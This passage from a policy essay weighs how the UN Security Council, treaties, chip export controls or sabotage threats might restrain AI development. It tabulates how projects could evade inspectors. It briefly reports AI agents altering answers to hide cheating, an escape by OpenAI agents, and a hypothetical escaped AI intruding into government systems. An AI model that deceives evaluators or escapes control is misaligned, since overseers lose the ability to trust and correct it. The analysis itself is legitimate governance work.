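Measures against another state have better prospects in theory, but there are few plausible targets. Britain and France have their own AI companies, but each could veto measures against itself. Most other countries that could host a very large project would need chips from the United States or China, so they would probably have a permanent member as a supplier and protector. If the supplier turned against the project, it could cut off the chips without the Council's approval, and a resolution would mainly stop other suppliers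 from replacing them. Governments already under sanctions, such as North Korea's, are the most likely targets, though Russia now shields North Korea.

The Council is most likely to agree on AI measures aimed at non-state actors. In the 2025 debate, Morocco suggested a measure like resolution 1540 for AI in the hands of terrorist groups, which fits China's stated priority. According to Xinhua, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, described his proposed ban on AI-made biological weapons as a narrow agreement that all countries could support. Negotiations would still be difficult. That September, members reportedly had tense talks over the wording on new technology even in a statement on terrorism, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

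Open models would be the hardest point. A terrorist group is unlikely to train a powerful model itself, but it could download one and remove the safeguards. An effective rule would therefore have to restrict which models companies publish, and China promotes open publication. A resolution that only required states to punish terrorists for misusing AI could win China's support and pass, but it would leave terrorists able to download open models, their main way of getting powerful AI.

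### What inspectors could see

| What they check | What they could see | How someone could hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records, serial numbers, a count on site | Smuggling, or resale through other countries |
| Data centre | Buildings, power lines and cooling equipment | Using many small sites, or renting capacity abroad |
| Training run | Computer logs, if the developer shares them | Splitting the run, or passing it off as ordinary customer use |
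| Finished model | How it behaves in tests | Keeping a copy elsewhere |
| Better training method | Very little | Not publishing it |

A project's visibility depends mostly on its size. A developer could reach the proposed limit of 10^24 operations in 90 days with about 320 H100 chips. With servers and cooling, each chip draws very roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the run would need less than half a megawatt, which an ordinary commercial building could supply. A run 1,000 times larger would need some 320,000 chips to finish in the same time and would draw about 450 megawatts, the output of a fair-sized power station. Satellites could spot that site, and the electricity company would know about it.

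Inspectors could therefore enforce a high limit much more reliably than a low one. But the easiest projects to see are the giant ones in the United States and China, which can veto action against them. The groups that the Council might agree to act against would mostly use copied software. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter and fits on a pocket-sized drive. That is easier to hide than Iraq's biological weapons programme, which inspectors missed for years even though it needed laboratories.

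Testing a model is also only a partial answer. According to Stanciuc, Bengio told the Council that AI agents had changed their answers to hide their cheating. Investigators can sometimes reconstruct what a system did from the victim's records, as Hugging Face did, but showing that a government ordered or tolerated those actions is much harder. Russia has argued that until states can reliably trace cyberattacks, Council debates about them risk becoming an exchange of unproven accusations. Russia has an obvious interest in making this argument, but tracing cyberattacks is technically difficult.

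Even a permanent member that voted for a measure might not comply with it. An American developer would stop training only if the US government forced it to. US law lets the president carry out sanctions under Article 41, but Congress can override those sanctions. In 1971 Congress allowed American companies to import chrome from Rhodesia despite the Council's embargo, and the exception lasted until 1977. The sanctions on Iran and North Korea have shown that the Council has no effective response when a permanent member breaks sanctions.

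### Whose lead would the limits protect?

The best argument for using the Council is that the alternatives give most countries no say. Without it, a few companies decide how much risk everyone runs, or one government decides to attack another's data centre. A Council decision needs votes from elected members as well as permanent ones, and the Council must state its demands publicly. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told members that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Interest is wide, with 128 of the 194 speakers in the General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioning AI, up from five in 2022.

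That interest is also a reason to doubt the Council, because most of those countries are not members. Egypt said in a 2024 debate on cyber threats that the Council "should not be utilized as a legislative body". Brazil wants it to respond to incidents involving AI but not to treat all of AI as a security matter. Developing countries said in the 2025 debate that they feared being left behind, and a limit on training could ensure that this happens.

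Suppose the Council barred new training runs above 10^24 operations but let companies keep their existing models, one of which was trained with 1,000 times that much computing. If better methods keep cutting the computing needed by a factor of three each year, a newcomer training at the limit would need a little over six years to match that model (3^6.3 ≈ 1,000). If a committee kept lowering the limit so that it stayed effective as methods improved, the newcomer would never catch up.

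If the danger is as great as Bengio believes, such a limit may be justified even though it freezes the current leaders' advantage. But he also named the concentration of power as one of the three main threats from AI, along with misuse and loss of control, so a limit could reduce one of these threats and worsen another. A fairer version would make the leading companies retire models above the limit, or give other countries access to them on equal terms. The permanent members are unlikely to offer either.

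### How much safeguards would help

An expiry date would help to stop an emergency measure from becoming permanent. But an AI company suspended for six months may permanently lose its position to rivals that keep training, even if its work turns out to be harmless. A pause for every developer working at the same level would be fairer, but permanent members of the Council could veto it to protect their own developers.

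Scientific findings could make a threat determination harder to dismiss as politics. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and in September 2026 the panel published a detailed account of the OpenAI agents' escape. According to Xinhua, Guterres says the panel gives all countries "the same evidence to work from". The Council could require a finding from the panel before suspending a project. Opponents would point out that Bengio, the panel's co-chair, has called for licensing of the most advanced AI, so it would be better to ask a separate group of experts.

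Council members have resisted even a mention of expert advice, so a formal requirement for it seems unlikely soon. Security Council Report suggests a more modest step, an informal expert group on technology. Britain started a similar group on protecting civilians in 2009 without a resolution, and no permanent member could veto a technology group started the same way. The group would give members better information but no power over AI developers.

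Independent review would matter most to a company under suspension. An official with powers like those of the Ombudsperson for the terrorist blacklist could examine the evidence and recommend lifting the suspension. That would protect the company from a weak case or a hostile rival government, but it would not help a country that objects to the limit itself. None of these safeguards can make up for a rule that exempts the states that write it.

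### Enforcement without the Council

A treaty body could avoid some of these problems. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would start with the United States and China, so Russia, France and Britain could not block it. Its inspectors would enter data centres with the parties' consent. But the United States and China, whose vetoes are the main obstacle in the Council, would both have to sign. Without the Council, the treaty could not bind countries that stay out.

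A coalition that controls the supply of chips can restrict them without the target's agreement. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines from the Netherlands, and American companies design many of them. The United States began restricting sales of the best ones to China in October 2022. These controls apply to chips, the part of AI that inspectors can count, and they are the only one of the three alternatives already in use. They have slowed Chinese developers, though DeepSeek trained its R1 model while they were in force, and they give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. They are a one-sided way to prevent a dangerous race because they do not restrain companies inside the coalition. Fu's complaint about countries forming "a petty us-vs.-them clique" will therefore persuade many governments that cannot buy the chips they want.

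In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to restrain each other by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, a rival could spy on the project, then damage it covertly or with cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centre. They want states to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities.

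The threat could work against a permanent member, whereas a Council measure cannot unless that member agrees to it. But only a few powerful states could make the threat credibly, and they would be judging disputes in which they had a stake. They would also have no trigger as clear as a missile launch is in nuclear deterrence, because nobody can say exactly when a training run becomes too dangerous to tolerate. A state might strike too early out of fear, or too late because the important advance was in software it could not see.

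A government could also mistake an accident for an attack. If an escaped American AI system broke into Chinese government computers, the intrusion could look just like a US intelligence operation, and Chinese leaders might retaliate before they learned otherwise. The incident channel that the two governments agreed on in September could help, provided each believed what the other told it.
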